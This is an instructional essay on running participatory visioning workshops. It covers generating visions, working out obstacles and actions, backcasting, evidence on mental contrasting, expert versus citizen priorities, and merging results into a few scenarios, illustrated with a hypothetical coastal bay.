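Most people need help to begin describing a desired future. In Participedia's entry on future workshops, the group first takes a walk or meditates, then turns its concerns into their opposites and adds ideas in writing. Small groups develop these into a role play, a fable, a news report, a painting or a fairy tale. A reversed concern such as "No sewage in August" is only a start, because it doesn't describe who is in the water or what they are doing.

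People who find it hard to start from a blank sheet may find it easier to describe one day in the future. In a method Puglisi calls futures biographies, each person imagines a particular day in detail, lists in order the events and decisions that made it possible, and then writes the story. She suggests doing this before the group meets, so that people can get used to thinking about the future, but warns that the stories are hard to summarise. If a workshop lasts only an afternoon, participants could describe just the day and leave the events and decisions for the later stages.

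Role play lets people try out a future by acting in it. In 2018 and 2019, a research project in Kyoto had people from the local food system play farmers, restaurant owners and officials on a food policy council, which the city did not yet have. Some played themselves and some took each other's roles. Vervoort and colleagues think this kept the visions grounded. The game also included budgets and unexpected events, which an organiser who wants to suspend constraints would leave out. At the bay, a hotel owner who plays the cleaner on her way home may learn something or may produce a caricature, so the cleaner should have the chance to correct him.

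The Kyoto players built their proposals from "seeds", small existing projects that depart from the norm. Participants combine two seeds and imagine a world in which the result is commonplace. At the bay, one seed might be a retired boatbuilder's Saturday class, and another a second-home owner who lends her flat to a nurse every winter. From these, participants could imagine a harbour where apprentices live in the holiday flats from October to May, an idea they would probably not have reached by reversing a complaint about dark windows.

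The group then needs to extract usable ideas from its stories and pictures. In the method described in Participedia's entry, everyone analyses them together and writes the good ideas on a pinboard, called an "idea store". Whoever writes down an idea is interpreting the story, so the performers should check the wording. Borri and Camarda report that free discussion in this phase often produces more effective and representative images than Delphi rounds, but is hard to record, so later stages can use only what the group finally agreed. A note-taker in each group and photographs of the drawings would preserve some of what is otherwise lost.

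### From a slogan to a usable vision

A vision has to be specific enough for people to identify what blocks it. "A vibrant, sustainable bay for everyone" is so vague that nobody opposes it and it has no particular obstacles. The facilitator can make such slogans more concrete by asking about people, places and times.

| Slogan | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A vibrant town | What is open on a wet Tuesday in February, and who is inside? | The bakery, the school and two cafés, full of people who live nearby |
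| Sustainable tourism | Who comes, when, and for how long? | Families who stay three weeks, in any month, and shop at the market |
| A living sea | What do people take out of the water? | Shellfish, all year round |
| Housing for all | Who has moved into the empty flats? | Hotel staff, including the cleaner, who now walks home |

Each answer gives the next stage something to work on. The three-week families, for example, will run into hotels that mostly sell weekends.

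If the answers still lack detail, the group can draw a futures wheel. Participants write one idea in the middle of a sheet, put its consequences in a ring around it, and add a second ring for the consequences of those. If hotel staff live in the flats, the primary school may regain a class, but the owners may lose their summer rents. The wheel shows drawbacks as well as benefits and helps people see who might object.

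Vervoort and colleagues also cite ten quality criteria by Arnim Wiek and David Iwaniec, who study sustainability. Three are especially useful at this stage: a vision should be tangible, its parts should fit together, and it should reflect people's desires in detail. Another criterion, plausibility, is hard to apply while participants are setting feasibility aside. Facilitators can still point out that a town cannot have both empty roads and forty coaches a day, which is a contradiction whatever the budget. In his doctoral dissertation, Iwaniec compared existing visioning methods with a set of guidelines like these and found that none followed them all. A workshop with one afternoon for visions will not follow them all either, and should concentrate on what the obstacles stage needs.

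### Why objections wait

Facilitators forbid remarks about cost, law or politics at this stage because such remarks narrow the options before anyone has developed them. Officials and specialists are usually best able to raise these objections, and others tend to believe them. An objection may also apply only to the first version of an idea. "The council can't force owners to let their flats" may be true, but the owner who lends hers to a nurse does so willingly. If the group drops the subject at the first objection, it never gets to this voluntary version.

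The ban on objections should cover only feasibility. A participant who says "I would hate to live there" is expressing a desire, and the facilitator should ask her to write it down. Objections about money or law can go on a separate sheet for the obstacles stage, which should reassure people who worry that the group will forget these objections.

The evidence for banning criticism is mixed. Diehl and Stroebe's results on the fear of judgement support the ban only indirectly, because they did not test a rule against criticism. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested such a rule in the United States and France in 2004. Groups encouraged to debate and even criticise generally did better than groups told not to criticise. But people in an experiment have much less to lose by arguing than a cleaner facing her employer. The ban still seems right for a mixed workshop, mainly because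 it protects the less powerful participants.

*Creating the Vision*, part of a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, takes almost the opposite approach. Practitioners inform participants about probable trends and policy choices while the vision is taking shape, to help them assess their options. This suits an authority that has to adopt the result, and it may stop people from planning for population growth that won't happen. But participants also hear what officials consider realistic before they have said what they want. Vervoort and colleagues prefer to develop the vision first and test it against outside conditions in a separate activity.

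The distant date is supposed to free people in a similar way. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope provided some support for this in 1998, when they found that people deciding about more distant activities gave more weight to how desirable the result was and less to how feasible it was, although the delays they studied were far shorter than thirty years. Jungk's passers-by in Vienna also show that people asked about the future can still think of everyday wants, such as a washing machine.

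When people imagine a distant date, they may stop worrying about the council's budget but still draw on the ideas they arrived with. CCAFS, an international research programme on climate and farming, developed scenarios in seven regions of the world over about ten years. Most of these scenarios either followed mainstream ideas of sustainable development or criticised market-led development. Vervoort and colleagues think there could have been more room for alternatives from the places themselves.

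The equipment can also bring present constraints back, because participants who are searching for the right key on the keyboard are not thinking about the bay. Borri and Camarda found it difficult to get people to express their desires freely when the communication tool was a practical obstacle.

### Whether images of the future guide conduct

Visioning rests on a theory that people's images of the future influence what they do now. In the 1950s, the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak argued from history that the rise and fall of a culture's images of the future precede or accompany the rise and fall of the culture itself. Elise Boulding, an American sociologist, translated his book into English and later ran workshops in which people imagined a world without weapons. Wendell Bell, another American sociologist, made a more cautious claim, quoted by Puglisi, that images of the future "help to shape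 the historical actions that people take".

Polak's history cannot show that the images caused anything, since a confident society may produce hopeful images because it is already doing well. An organiser needs only the narrower claim that people who share a vision are more likely to act on it.

Planners adopted visioning without much evidence for it. Shipley's *Visioning in planning* (2002) found a basis for some of the assumptions behind visioning but "profound weaknesses" in parts of the theory. The history in Shipley and Michela's *Can Vision Motivate Planning Action?* (2006) helps explain why. Planners did not use the term in the mid-1980s, but it was common a decade later. Many had picked up the idea from popular management books and combined it with public participation. Those books mainly described the success of visionary company leaders, which is poor evidence about towns whose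 residents write a vision together.

Shipley and Michela propose that a vision leads to action in several steps. People judge a vision partly by whether it fits their values and whether they, their families or their community would be better off. A favourable judgement motivates them, and they may then volunteer, donate or vote for it. This process can fail at any step. For example, a hotel owner may like the idea of a town that is lively all year but still vote against a charge on second homes.

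Their controlled experiments support part of this chain, since seemingly minor changes in a vision's content affected people's motivation. But the participants were responding to visions they were given, so the results may not apply to people who write their own. Motivated people also don't always act, and picturing a happy outcome can reduce effort unless people then consider the obstacles.

### When a vision changes anything

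Vervoort and colleagues wrote their guide to explain how visions come to change society. They think a text or picture is rarely powerful by itself, and that the process around it matters more. Ideally, a policy or social movement would already need the vision. The people who could act on it, those it would affect and those with relevant knowledge would all join early, if possible while the organisers are still designing the process, and someone would track what happens to the vision afterwards.

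Timing is the easiest of these conditions to check. Officials have much more reason to read the result if the group at the bay finishes two months before the council revises its land-use plan than if it finishes two months after.

The guide's two main cases suggest that projects give up some freedom when they seek to influence policy. CCAFS fitted its work to the timetables of national governments, and several of them changed their plans as a result, with edits ranging from small insertions to whole new sections. However, the work then followed national concerns, which may have left less room for critical voices. The Kyoto project was freer, but it had no existing policy to amend. Its participants reported more interest in a real food policy council, and work to set one up began afterwards.

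Vervoort has co-written studies of CCAFS, so this is partly a practitioner's view of his own field. CCAFS used mainly exploratory scenarios to test draft plans, so it is better evidence about timing than about the effect of desired futures.

Vervoort and colleagues recommend that the story include people who are working for change. They cite Wright and colleagues, who found that stories of different futures moved people towards action mainly when they identified with such a group. A vision of the bay could therefore show residents repairing the slipway and arguing with the council, as well as the finished harbour. A future in which some disputes continue is also easier to believe.

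### How visions go wrong

Comparing a vision with the list of concerns easily shows whether it only restates a complaint. Borrowed official language is harder to notice because it sounds like agreement. People who attend many meetings bring words such as "resilient", "smart" and "circular". According to Vervoort and colleagues, "the circular economy" can mean a radical break with growth or something compatible with it, so two people can vote for a circular bay and want opposite things. To test a vision, the facilitator can replace the bay's name with another town's. If the text still works, the group has not yet described its own future.

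When consensus is forced, the group's vision usually loses detail. Participants mention shellfish, apprentices and a quiet cove on their individual cards, but together they promise "balanced development". Ziegler, as Puglisi quotes him, wanted participants to question and criticise each other in search of a shared vision, and Wiek and Iwaniec also list "shared" among their criteria. A shared vision suits a community that needs one plan, but in a workshop meant to produce alternatives, only the people who want a vision need to share it. Vervoort and colleagues warn that processes meant to widen the range of futures considered often narrow it unintentionally, for instance when one kind of expertise dominates.

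People can also agree on a phrase while wanting different things. When they say they want a town that is "lively in winter", a hotel owner may mean conferences, a fisherman may mean a working harbour at five in the morning, and a retired couple may mean having some quiet neighbours. The facilitator can ask each of them to describe the same street at the same hour, then compare the descriptions. Some conflicts will disappear, because conference guests are rarely on the quay at five in the morning. Others will remain, such as whether a road should reach the cove beyond the lighthouse. The facilitator should keep separate visions for people who disagree about the road.

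### The newcomer in Rabat and the absent owners in Izmir

The visions also depend on who takes part. The Rabat group recast its economic visions in religious and social terms after an institutional leader joined, which Borri and colleagues consider an enrichment. They argue that ignoring what newcomers know can lead to simplified scenarios that people do not share and that therefore have no effect.

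This reading is plausible. The workshop was about globalisation and a free trade zone, which invites economic answers, and the officials, academics and NGO staff may have thought religion was out of place. A senior person can make it acceptable to raise a subject others have avoided. If so, the newcomer's authority would have helped people say what they already wanted.

But the others may have given in. Borri and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that power affects what groups can achieve together, but do not discuss whether it explains this case.

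Borri and Camarda thought they saw the Rabat group drift towards social and environmental criteria, and tentatively credited this to interaction within the group. The accounts do not make clear whether the drift began before the leader arrived. If it did, the leader may have put into words a change that was already happening. If not, what looked like mutual learning may have been largely one person's influence. The accounts may even describe different changes, since environmental criteria are not religious ones.

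Enrichment would be more likely if religious or social themes were already present in the early entries, if people later developed them with details of their own, or if the economic visions had survived beside the new ones. Borri and colleagues describe a "deep redefinition", which sounds more like replacement than addition. This wording slightly favours the authority reading, but it is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

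Organisers can plan for late arrivals so that they don't have to guess afterwards why a group changed direction. The facilitator saves the existing visions before the newcomer speaks. Everyone then writes one more card at the same time, so that the newcomer's card doesn't stand out. Each person privately chooses which visions to develop from a list that still includes the earlier ones. If the group still changes direction, it has probably been persuaded.

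In Izmir, people from tourism, industry, farming and the town took part, but nobody represented the foreign owners of second homes. Borri and colleagues judge the resulting visions complex but incomplete. The participants could describe the houses, but probably knew much less about whether the owners planned to retire there, rent them out in winter or sell. A vision that fills empty flats with apprentices depends on those plans. Someone could play an absent owner to remind the group that these people exist, but would have to guess what they want.

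Adding the owners later, as Borri and colleagues suggest, could repeat the difficulty in Rabat. The owners have property and money, and residents who have already settled on a vision may take a late contribution as a demand. It would be better to ask the owners for their visions during the workshop, using the same date and the same Tuesday morning. Participants could then compare the two sets before committing to either.

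## Working out obstacles, actions and resources

Once the visions are on the wall, the facilitator brings back the limits everyone had set aside, and participants work through the obstacles, actions and resources for one vision at a time. Borri and Camarda consider this work more routine than the fantasy phase and so better suited to fixed steps. They also describe it as nested, because each answer depends on an earlier one, and hard to run on computers.

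### One vision, from obstacle to owner

In one vision, hotel staff live within walking distance of work, in flats that used to stand empty. The facilitator asks what would stop this from happening next year. Participants write the obstacles on cards, sort them by who could remove each one, and only then propose actions.

| Obstacle | Who could remove it | Action | Resources | Owner of the action |
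|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which flats stand empty | The council | Compare water use with the property register | Two weeks of a clerk's time; permission to use the data | The housing officer |
| Landlords fear that tenants won't leave in June | Landlords and hotels | Hotels rent the flats from October to May and house their staff there | A standard contract; a day of a lawyer's time | The hotel association |
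| Many flats have no heating | Landlords | Lend landlords the cost, to be repaid from winter rents | A loan fund; electricians | A local savings bank |
| The council has no power to charge second homes | Parliament | Ask for the power, together with other coastal towns | Support from those towns; a member of parliament to propose it | The mayor |

Sorting the obstacles shows what kind of action makes sense. The hotels could start renting flats this winter, but the mayor can only ask parliament to change the law. If only parliament can remove nearly all the obstacles, the group's plan is mostly lobbying, and the group should know this before it promises anyone a flat. No one can remove some obstacles locally, such as hotter summers, so the group has to change the vision to allow for them.

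The last column is an addition to Borri and Camarda's stages. An owner is a person or body that agrees to take the first step. If nobody from the savings bank is in the room, the group should write down who will ask the bank, and by when. The follow-up is the time to check whether the owners did what they agreed to do.

The cleaner may notice that the second action would make her move out in June, when the hotel needs her most. Each of the four rows looks complete, but together they do not give her a home for the whole year. The group could add a fifth obstacle, that landlords earn most of their income in August, and look for flats that nobody lets to tourists. It could also decide that the vision covers only winter, but then it should rewrite the vision openly.

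A chain can also look complete but contain almost nothing. Suppose another group wants to eat shellfish from the bay all year round. It writes "pollution" as the obstacle, "reduce pollution" as the action, "funding and political will" as the resources and "the authorities" as the owner. The action only restates the vision, because the shellfish become safe to eat when pollution falls.

Fixing a vague action starts with the obstacle, since a vague obstacle rarely leads to a precise action. The facilitator asks where the pollution comes from and when. The water company's engineer explains that the treatment plant overflows on August evenings, when people shower after the beach. The group can now propose a tank that holds the evening flow until the plant has room for it at night. The tank needs a site, a permit and money, and the engineer agrees to bring a cost estimate in March. If most of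 the sewage comes down the river instead, the plan is wrong, but it is specific enough for someone to discover the mistake, which "reduce pollution" was not.

Facilitators can check any chain by asking the group to imagine that the action has succeeded. If the obstacle would remain, the action is too weak or addresses something else.

### How four short lists become 120 chains

Borri and Camarda warn that moving from obstacles to policies and then to resources can easily cause a "combinatorial explosion", in which the items multiply until nobody can manage them. They wrote before the Rabat workshop had finished and give no counts for these stages, but an invented example shows the scale. If the bay group has five visions and lists four obstacles to each vision, three actions for each obstacle and two resources for each action, it has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 chains, which take four hours to discuss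 at two minutes each. At the same rates, one vision for each of the 17 concerns left in Rabat would have produced 408 chains and more than thirteen hours of discussion.

With three visions, two obstacles, two actions and one resource, the total falls to 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12 chains, which take 24 minutes. No list has lost more than two items, but the group has dropped nine tenths of the chains. The four cuts also remove different things.

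| Cut, made alone | Chains left out of 120 | What the group loses |
|---|---|---|
| Five visions to three | 72 | Two possible futures, and perhaps the interest of the people who wanted them |
| Four obstacles per vision to two | 60 | Two barriers that will still block the vision |
| Three actions per obstacle to two | 80 | A fallback if the other actions fail |
| Two resources per action to one | 60 | Something the action may not work without |

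A group can usually drop a vision or an action and still have others, but it usually has to overcome every obstacle and obtain every resource. A flat without heating stays empty in winter even if the group has solved the contract problem, and a loan fund needs both money and someone to run it. Leaving out obstacles is therefore the most dangerous way to save time, because it makes the plan look easier without making it more likely to work.

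It would be safer to keep three visions, all four obstacles, the best action for each obstacle and both resources. This gives 3 × 4 × 1 × 2 = 24 chains, which take 48 minutes. The other actions can stay on a reserve list. The distinction between obstacles and actions isn't perfect, since some obstacles are trivial and some actions only work together, but it gives the facilitator a reason to cut actions before obstacles.

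There are more than 120 possible plans. If all four obstacles block a vision and the group has three actions to choose from for each obstacle, it can combine them in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways. Five visions make 405 plans, even before considering resources. A group can't compare that many. It only needs one workable combination for each vision and a note of which actions it could swap for others.

Groups can also save time by merging obstacles that block several visions. If the council's dependence on income from building permits blocks four of the five visions, one card is enough. But groups may mistakenly merge different problems because they are described in the same words. For example, permit income may make the council reluctant to protect a cove but have little to do with its failure to heat flats.

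Dividing the visions among smaller groups saves time too, but two groups may then plan to spend the same money. For example, one may pay for the tank with the charge on second homes while another uses that charge for the heating loans. Someone has to add up the resources across all the groups before merging their results into scenarios. Borri and Camarda accept that some simplification is necessary and that it may make the scenarios less rich and less representative.

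### Backcasting from the desired date

The chains so far run forward from today's obstacles. In backcasting, the group starts at the desired date and works backward, asking what must already be in place for each step to happen. People who wrote a futures biography before the workshop have already done a small version of this.

Suppose the vision is for 300 formerly empty flats to be lived in year-round by 2056. The group first asks how long the building work would take. If local builders can insulate and heat 15 flats a year, the work will take 20 years and must start by 2036. The loan fund must have money by then. If it takes three years to build up from the charge on second homes, the charge has to begin in 2033. Parliament must first grant the power to levy it, which might take four years, so the towns need to submit their request by 2029. To meet that date, the mayor should start looking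 for allies in 2027.

These milestones change the group's priorities. In the table of obstacles, the request to parliament seemed like a later task because nobody in the room could grant it, but in the backcast it has one of the nearest deadlines. A forward chain contains no dates, so a group can easily spend its first years on whatever is simplest to start.

Backcasting can also reveal obstacles that don't exist yet. If the town becomes lively in winter, rents may rise until hotel staff can no longer afford the flats. Nobody would list this as an obstacle today, but someone might think of it when the facilitator asks what lets the staff stay in their homes in 2050.

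However, every interval in such a plan is an estimate, and the errors add up. Participants also need to know how long laws and building work usually take, which favours officials and engineers. The cleaner can name an obstacle from experience much more easily than she can estimate when a law will change. A backcast also tends to produce a single route, which may fail if outside conditions change, so some teams repeat the backcast under several sets of conditions.

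The forward chain suits a mixed group that has one afternoon and several visions. Backcasting is better for one or two visions that depend on slow steps in a fixed order, such as new laws, sewers or training. A workshop with enough time can use both, first finding the obstacles and actions, then arranging the chosen actions backwards from the target date.

### What mental contrasting adds

Psychologists have a further reason for moving from a vision to its obstacles. According to Gabriele Oettingen's theory of fantasy realisation, people who only imagine a happy future enjoy it in advance and feel no need to act, while those who only think about what is wrong have no direction in which to act. In mental contrasting, a person first imagines the desired future and then the part of present reality that stands in its way, which leads them to consider whether they can overcome it. Oettingen predicts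 that people who expect to succeed will then commit strongly to the goal, and that those who expect to fail will let it go.

Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, tested this in four experiments in Berlin. In the first, 136 female students each named their most important problem with another person and rated how likely it was to end happily. They then listed, in keywords, four good things about a happy ending and four obstacles to it. One group imagined and described two of the good things and two of the obstacles, alternating between the two kinds and starting with a good thing. A second group described only good things, and a third only obstacles. Afterwards, everyone completed sentences about the problem, and the researchers counted how many were plans.

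In the group that contrasted the two, students who thought success more likely made more plans. The correlation was 0.44, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. It was 0 in both other groups. The second experiment, with 95 students, was about studying abroad, and measured two weeks later how disappointed they would be never to do it. Disappointment was correlated with expectations in the contrasting group (0.46) but hardly at all in the others (0.03 and −0.09).

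The third experiment is the most relevant to a workshop because it also tested the reverse order. Its 168 students again worked on personal problems. Oettingen and her colleagues asked them how energetic they felt and, two weeks later, how soon they had taken their two hardest steps. The table shows how each answer correlated with the students' expectations of success.

| What the students described | Feeling energetic | Acting sooner |
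|---|---|---|
| Desired future first, then obstacles | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Desired future only | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Obstacles only | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Obstacles first, then desired future | 0.21 | −0.05 |

Oettingen and colleagues conclude that people have to start from the desired future to see present reality as an obstacle to it. If they start from the present, they see the future only as a pleasant relief. The fourth experiment, in which teachers rated the effort and mathematics grades of 90 male students, also supported the theory, but it did not include the reverse order.

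This raises a doubt about methods that open with complaints. A future workshop that stopped after the fantasy phase would follow roughly the order that failed. The obstacle stage adds the missing step by turning to obstacles after the vision, but none of the experiments tested the full sequence of complaints, vision and obstacles. The evidence on order is also thin. It comes from one experiment with about forty students in each group, and the difference between the two orders in how energetic students felt would just miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Organisers therefore have little reason to drop the critique phase, but they do have a reason to keep the obstacle stage when time runs short.

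The experiments also suggest that listing obstacles isn't enough. Every student had written the keywords, including those whose commitment did not follow their expectations. A facilitator could ask each person to choose the most important obstacle and describe how it would get in the way on a particular day.

The correlations measure how closely people's commitment followed their expectations after mental contrasting, which did not simply make everyone keener. A participant who thinks a vision is hopeless may therefore care less about it afterwards. That would help a group that has too many visions. But people's expectations also reflect how others have treated them. The cleaner may give up on a feasible flat because nothing she has asked for has ever happened, while the hotel owner persists with a poor idea because his ideas usually go ahead. It would be sensible to check the facts about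 an obstacle before anyone drops a vision because of it.

The theory's claim that people with low expectations let go has weaker evidence than its other half. In the first and third experiments, students with low expectations who contrasted did not make significantly fewer plans or wait significantly longer than the others. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of a related 2012 study, which was done in 2026 and failed. Among people with low expectations, those who contrasted did not differ significantly from a control group.

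The latest meta-analysis of practical results across all kinds of goals appears to be Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*. It combined 24 results from 21 field studies with 15,907 people. Participants used mental contrasting and then made an if-then plan, such as "if it rains, I will exercise indoors". On average, they did 0.34 standard deviations better than the control groups, which would put a typical participant ahead of about 63% of a control group. Correcting for missing studies with weak results lowered the figure to 0.24, or about 60%.

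The true effect may be smaller still when many people use the technique without help. Two studies of online courses, which included 87% of all the participants, found effects of only 0.09 and 0.06. Wang and colleagues also found a larger effect when an experimenter worked with people directly (0.47) than when people followed written materials (0.28), which slightly favours a facilitator over a worksheet. *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (2019), a meta-analysis by Cross and Sheffield with 1,528 participants, reports that contrasting without if-then plans had an effect of 0.28 on health outcomes up to four weeks later. Adding the plans made no clear difference in that meta-analysis.

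All these results concern what individuals do about goals they can largely pursue themselves. *Mental contrasting promotes effective self-regulation for the benefits of groups* (Kim, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2025) reports three experiments a little closer to a workshop, in which people thought about contributing to their families and friends, workplace teams or sports teams. Among those who contrasted, people with higher expectations contributed more over the following one to three weeks. Among those who only imagined the good future, how much people contributed did not depend on their expectations. But each person contrasted alone, and the groups already existed, whereas stakeholders who first met on the morning of a workshop have much weaker ties to one another.

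The members of a planning group may also have quite different expectations, and most of them can't remove the main obstacles themselves. *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups* adds that strong commitment to a shared goal does not by itself lead to cooperation when individual and group interests conflict. With the flats, for example, every landlord might like a lively town in winter but prefer that the others give up their August rents.

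Groups may get more from planning together. *Planning and Performance in Small Groups* reports that small groups performed better after making if-then plans that began with "we". At the bay, this could be "if the council publishes its draft land-use plan, we will send in our list of flats within a week". A plan like this takes a minute to write and gives the group something definite to do. The main reason to name obstacles in a workshop is still that a plan has to deal with them. The psychology adds modest support.

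### Participants or experts as authors of the actions

Residents can usually say what blocks a vision, but they may not know which actions are legal, affordable or technically possible. CIVISTI, a European project on research policy, dealt with this by having citizens write visions of the future and experts turn them into research priorities and policy recommendations. The experts may lose some of what the citizens wanted in doing so.

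A later project, CASI, used the same method in 2015 and kept enough records for a comparison. Repo and Matschoss (2019) report in *Considering expert takeovers in citizen involvement processes* that 230 citizens in 12 countries produced 50 visions of a sustainable future. In a two-day workshop in Copenhagen, 22 experts chose 27 of these visions and wrote a research priority from each. The experts then ranked the priorities. Afterwards, 184 people, mostly the same citizens, also ranked them and judged how well they matched the visions.

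The experts favoured technical subjects. They took up 85% of the visions about energy, 75% of those about food and 73% of those about public transport, but only 33% to 38% of those about education, social change and personal working time. The numbers are small, with only six or seven visions on energy. A vision about transport may also be easier to turn into a research question than one about respect between neighbours. The gap is still wide enough to matter, because visions the experts passed over could not appear in the later ranking.

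The experts and citizens also disagreed in how they ranked what remained. The correlation between their rankings was only 0.145, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experts ranked better electricity transmission first, while the citizens ranked it twelfth. The citizens' first choice, support for local farming and food distribution, was nineteenth on the experts' list. The citizens' rankings in nine countries correlated with the combined citizen ranking, but some correlation was automatic because the combined ranking included each country's ranking.

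Citizens nevertheless thought the experts had represented their visions fairly well, giving the translations an average score of 3.53, where 3 meant faithful to a moderate degree and 4 to a large degree. One vision called for an end to nuclear power and the disappearance of big energy monopolies. The experts turned this into a priority for research on business models and changing institutions, and the version that Repo and Matschoss quote doesn't mention nuclear power. The citizens accepted that this priority matched the vision but ranked it eighteenth, while the experts ranked it second.

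CIMULACT, another project that used the method, offers similar evidence. CORDIS's *Citizen involvement makes a unique contribution to more socially grounded research priorities* summarises a comparison between 16 expert reports and 46 research topics based on citizens' proposals. The experts tended to emphasise technology, while the citizens tended to emphasise human and community values.

None of this shows that the experts were wrong. They may have known which problems research could solve, and a local plan for a bay differs from a European research programme. Repo and Matschoss see the difference between the two groups as the reason to involve both. They object to experts who replace the citizens' priorities and still claim to speak for the citizens. They recommend going back to the citizens' contributions at every later step, and publishing the citizens' ranking when someone argues for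 an expert's favourite.

In a planning workshop, it seems best for participants to name the obstacles and state what an action must achieve and for whom. Experts can then propose several ways to achieve this, with rough costs and legal conditions, and the participants choose among them. In CASI, experts also decided which visions deserved actions, but they should not do so in a planning workshop. If a vision is hard to translate into actions, they can explain why and leave it posted with the others.

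Participants should rank the finished actions as well as check their wording. An expert might turn the cleaner's vision of staff living in the empty flats into "a study of the seasonal rental market". The cleaner could agree that the study follows from her vision and still rank it last, because it would not give her anywhere to live.

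## Merging the results into a few scenarios

By the end of the fifth stage, each group has several visions with their obstacles, actions and resources. Each group then combines this material into two or three scenarios. Together, the groups merge similar scenarios, turning the initial six to nine into three or four.

Suppose one group at the bay has four visions: hotel staff live in flats that used to stand empty, people eat local shellfish all year, the cove beyond the lighthouse stays wild, and a conference hotel above the cove brings visitors in winter. The last two are incompatible, so the group needs at least two scenarios and can start one from each. It then decides where the other visions fit. The shellfish and the staff flats may fit both, and a vision can appear in more than one scenario. A group that starts with the visions everyone likes can easily end up with one long scenario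 and a few visions that don't fit into it.

The second merge needs more care because the groups have not heard each other's discussions. Suppose the residents call their scenario "Open all winter" and the hotel owners call theirs "Twelve-month season". Both describe a busy town in February, but the residents want hotel staff in the empty flats, and the owners want conference guests there. If there are too few flats for both, the groups have to divide them or keep two scenarios. This conflict isn't clear from the titles, so someone from each group should read the other's full text before the merge. Both groups should be able to recognise their own future in the joint version.

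In the second merge, organisers can also see which ideas came from more than one group. If three groups working separately describe much the same harbour, the idea probably doesn't depend on one persuasive person. A scenario from a single group can still be good, but it lacks this support, so it helps to record how many groups each final scenario came from.

### Why only three or four

The time needed to compare scenarios in pairs grows faster than the number of scenarios. Three scenarios make three pairs, four make six, six make 15 and nine make 36. At ten minutes a pair, a group can compare four scenarios in an hour but needs six hours for nine. The texts may also be long. The six scenarios of MED 2050, the study of Mediterranean futures, fill nearly 70 pages.

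The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the figure to about four. The items were things like digits and words, which are far simpler than scenarios, and people comparing scenarios can look back at the page. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But in 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on having too many options and found an average effect close to zero.

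None of this research gives a maximum number of scenarios. Three or four is a working convention, and the best argument for it is that a group has time to discuss only a few in an afternoon. With only two, people readily treat one as the good scenario and the other as the bad one. Three can have a similar problem if they differ only in degree, such as few, some or many visitors, because the middle one then looks like the sensible choice.

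### What Rabat lost

Borri and Camarda originally planned a more ambitious workshop in Rabat than the one that took place. Three groups of experts, from public associations, universities and NGOs, would each have built scenarios from government data and scientific sources, and the interactive session would have started from these scenarios. A larger group of experts and non-experts would have checked the assumptions, the plausibility of the developments and the interpretation of the local context.

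In the end one mixed group did all the work, so nobody could tell whether officials and NGO staff, working separately, would have wanted similar futures. It also meant that the only people in the process who judged the scenarios were those who had written them.

An organiser in the same position can recover some of this. Before the mixed group starts, participants can spend half an hour sketching the future they want, either alone or with others in the same role. The facilitator can later compare these sketches with the final scenarios. For the outside check, the organiser can send the draft scenarios to ten people who did not take part and ask which assumptions are wrong, what could not happen and what is missing.

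The final Rabat scenarios are hard to trace. Borri and Camarda wrote while the workshop was still under way and promised an official report and a comparative paper. Camarda and Grassini (2003) edited the volume from the Rabat conference of April 2002, *Local resources and global trades*, in the series Options Méditerranéennes. No title in CIHEAM's list of its contents refers to the workshop's results. The most likely place to find the scenarios is *Visioning the regional future* (Barbanente, Camarda and colleagues, 2007), a later article by members of the same team. It analyses how local stakeholders imagined the Rabat and Casablanca region changing under globalisation.

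### Merging by theme, by values or on two axes

Organisers can merge scenarios in at least six ways.

| Way of merging | What people do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| By theme | Put scenarios on the same subject together | There are dozens of short scenarios |
| By values | Put scenarios together if people want them for the same reasons | People agree on measures but perhaps not on aims |
| On two axes | Pick two open choices and place each scenario in one of four corners | The group has about an hour |
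| By morphological table | Describe every scenario by the same list of choices and check which answers fit together | The scenarios have many parts |
| By negotiation in pairs | Two groups at a time work out a joint scenario | Several groups have detailed, conflicting plans |
| By vote | Choose by majority | Discussion has failed and someone needs a decision |

EUMEPLAT, an EU research project on digital media platforms, used themes to merge its scenarios. *The EUMEPLAT Delphi+ Workshops* (Carpentier and Hroch, 2023) describes four workshops with 29 participants in total, including artists, journalists, academics and activists. Small subgroups had twenty minutes to write three scenarios on each of five topics. At the end, participants arranged the scenarios from most to least likely, presented them to each other and chose five. The plan was for three subgroups to produce 45 scenarios between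 them and for the final session to last 45 minutes, which left one minute per scenario, including the time to choose.

Participants wrote 35 scenarios on one of the topics, conflict and communication technologies, but researchers did the published merging. In *Imaginings of the Future of Conflict and Communication Technologies*, Carpentier and Miconi (2024) added four essays by project members, including two of their own, and sorted everything into six clusters, which they call scenarios for convenience. Four are negative: a takeover by technology companies or the military, more armed conflict, more conflict within democracies, and harm to the environment and society. The other two are hopeful. In one, bodies such as the European Union protect people, and in the other, the culture changes.

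The cluster about protective institutions includes one card on which the EU provides a safe digital space and another on which Europe goes offline and takes up organic farming. No government could do both, so a council would need to put them in separate scenarios. The clusters still suit the study, because Carpentier and Miconi wanted to map how people imagine the future, and both cards express hope in Europe.

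Merging by values means asking people why they want something. A biologist and a retired couple at the bay may both want fewer hotels, the biologist because of the sewage and the couple because of the noise. If a bigger treatment plant cleaned up the water, the biologist would no longer object to hotels, but the couple still would. The facilitator can find such differences by asking whether people would still want a measure if the problem behind it were solved. This takes longer than sorting by theme, and the facilitator has to do it with the participants, because staff who sort the cards later can only guess at the reasons.

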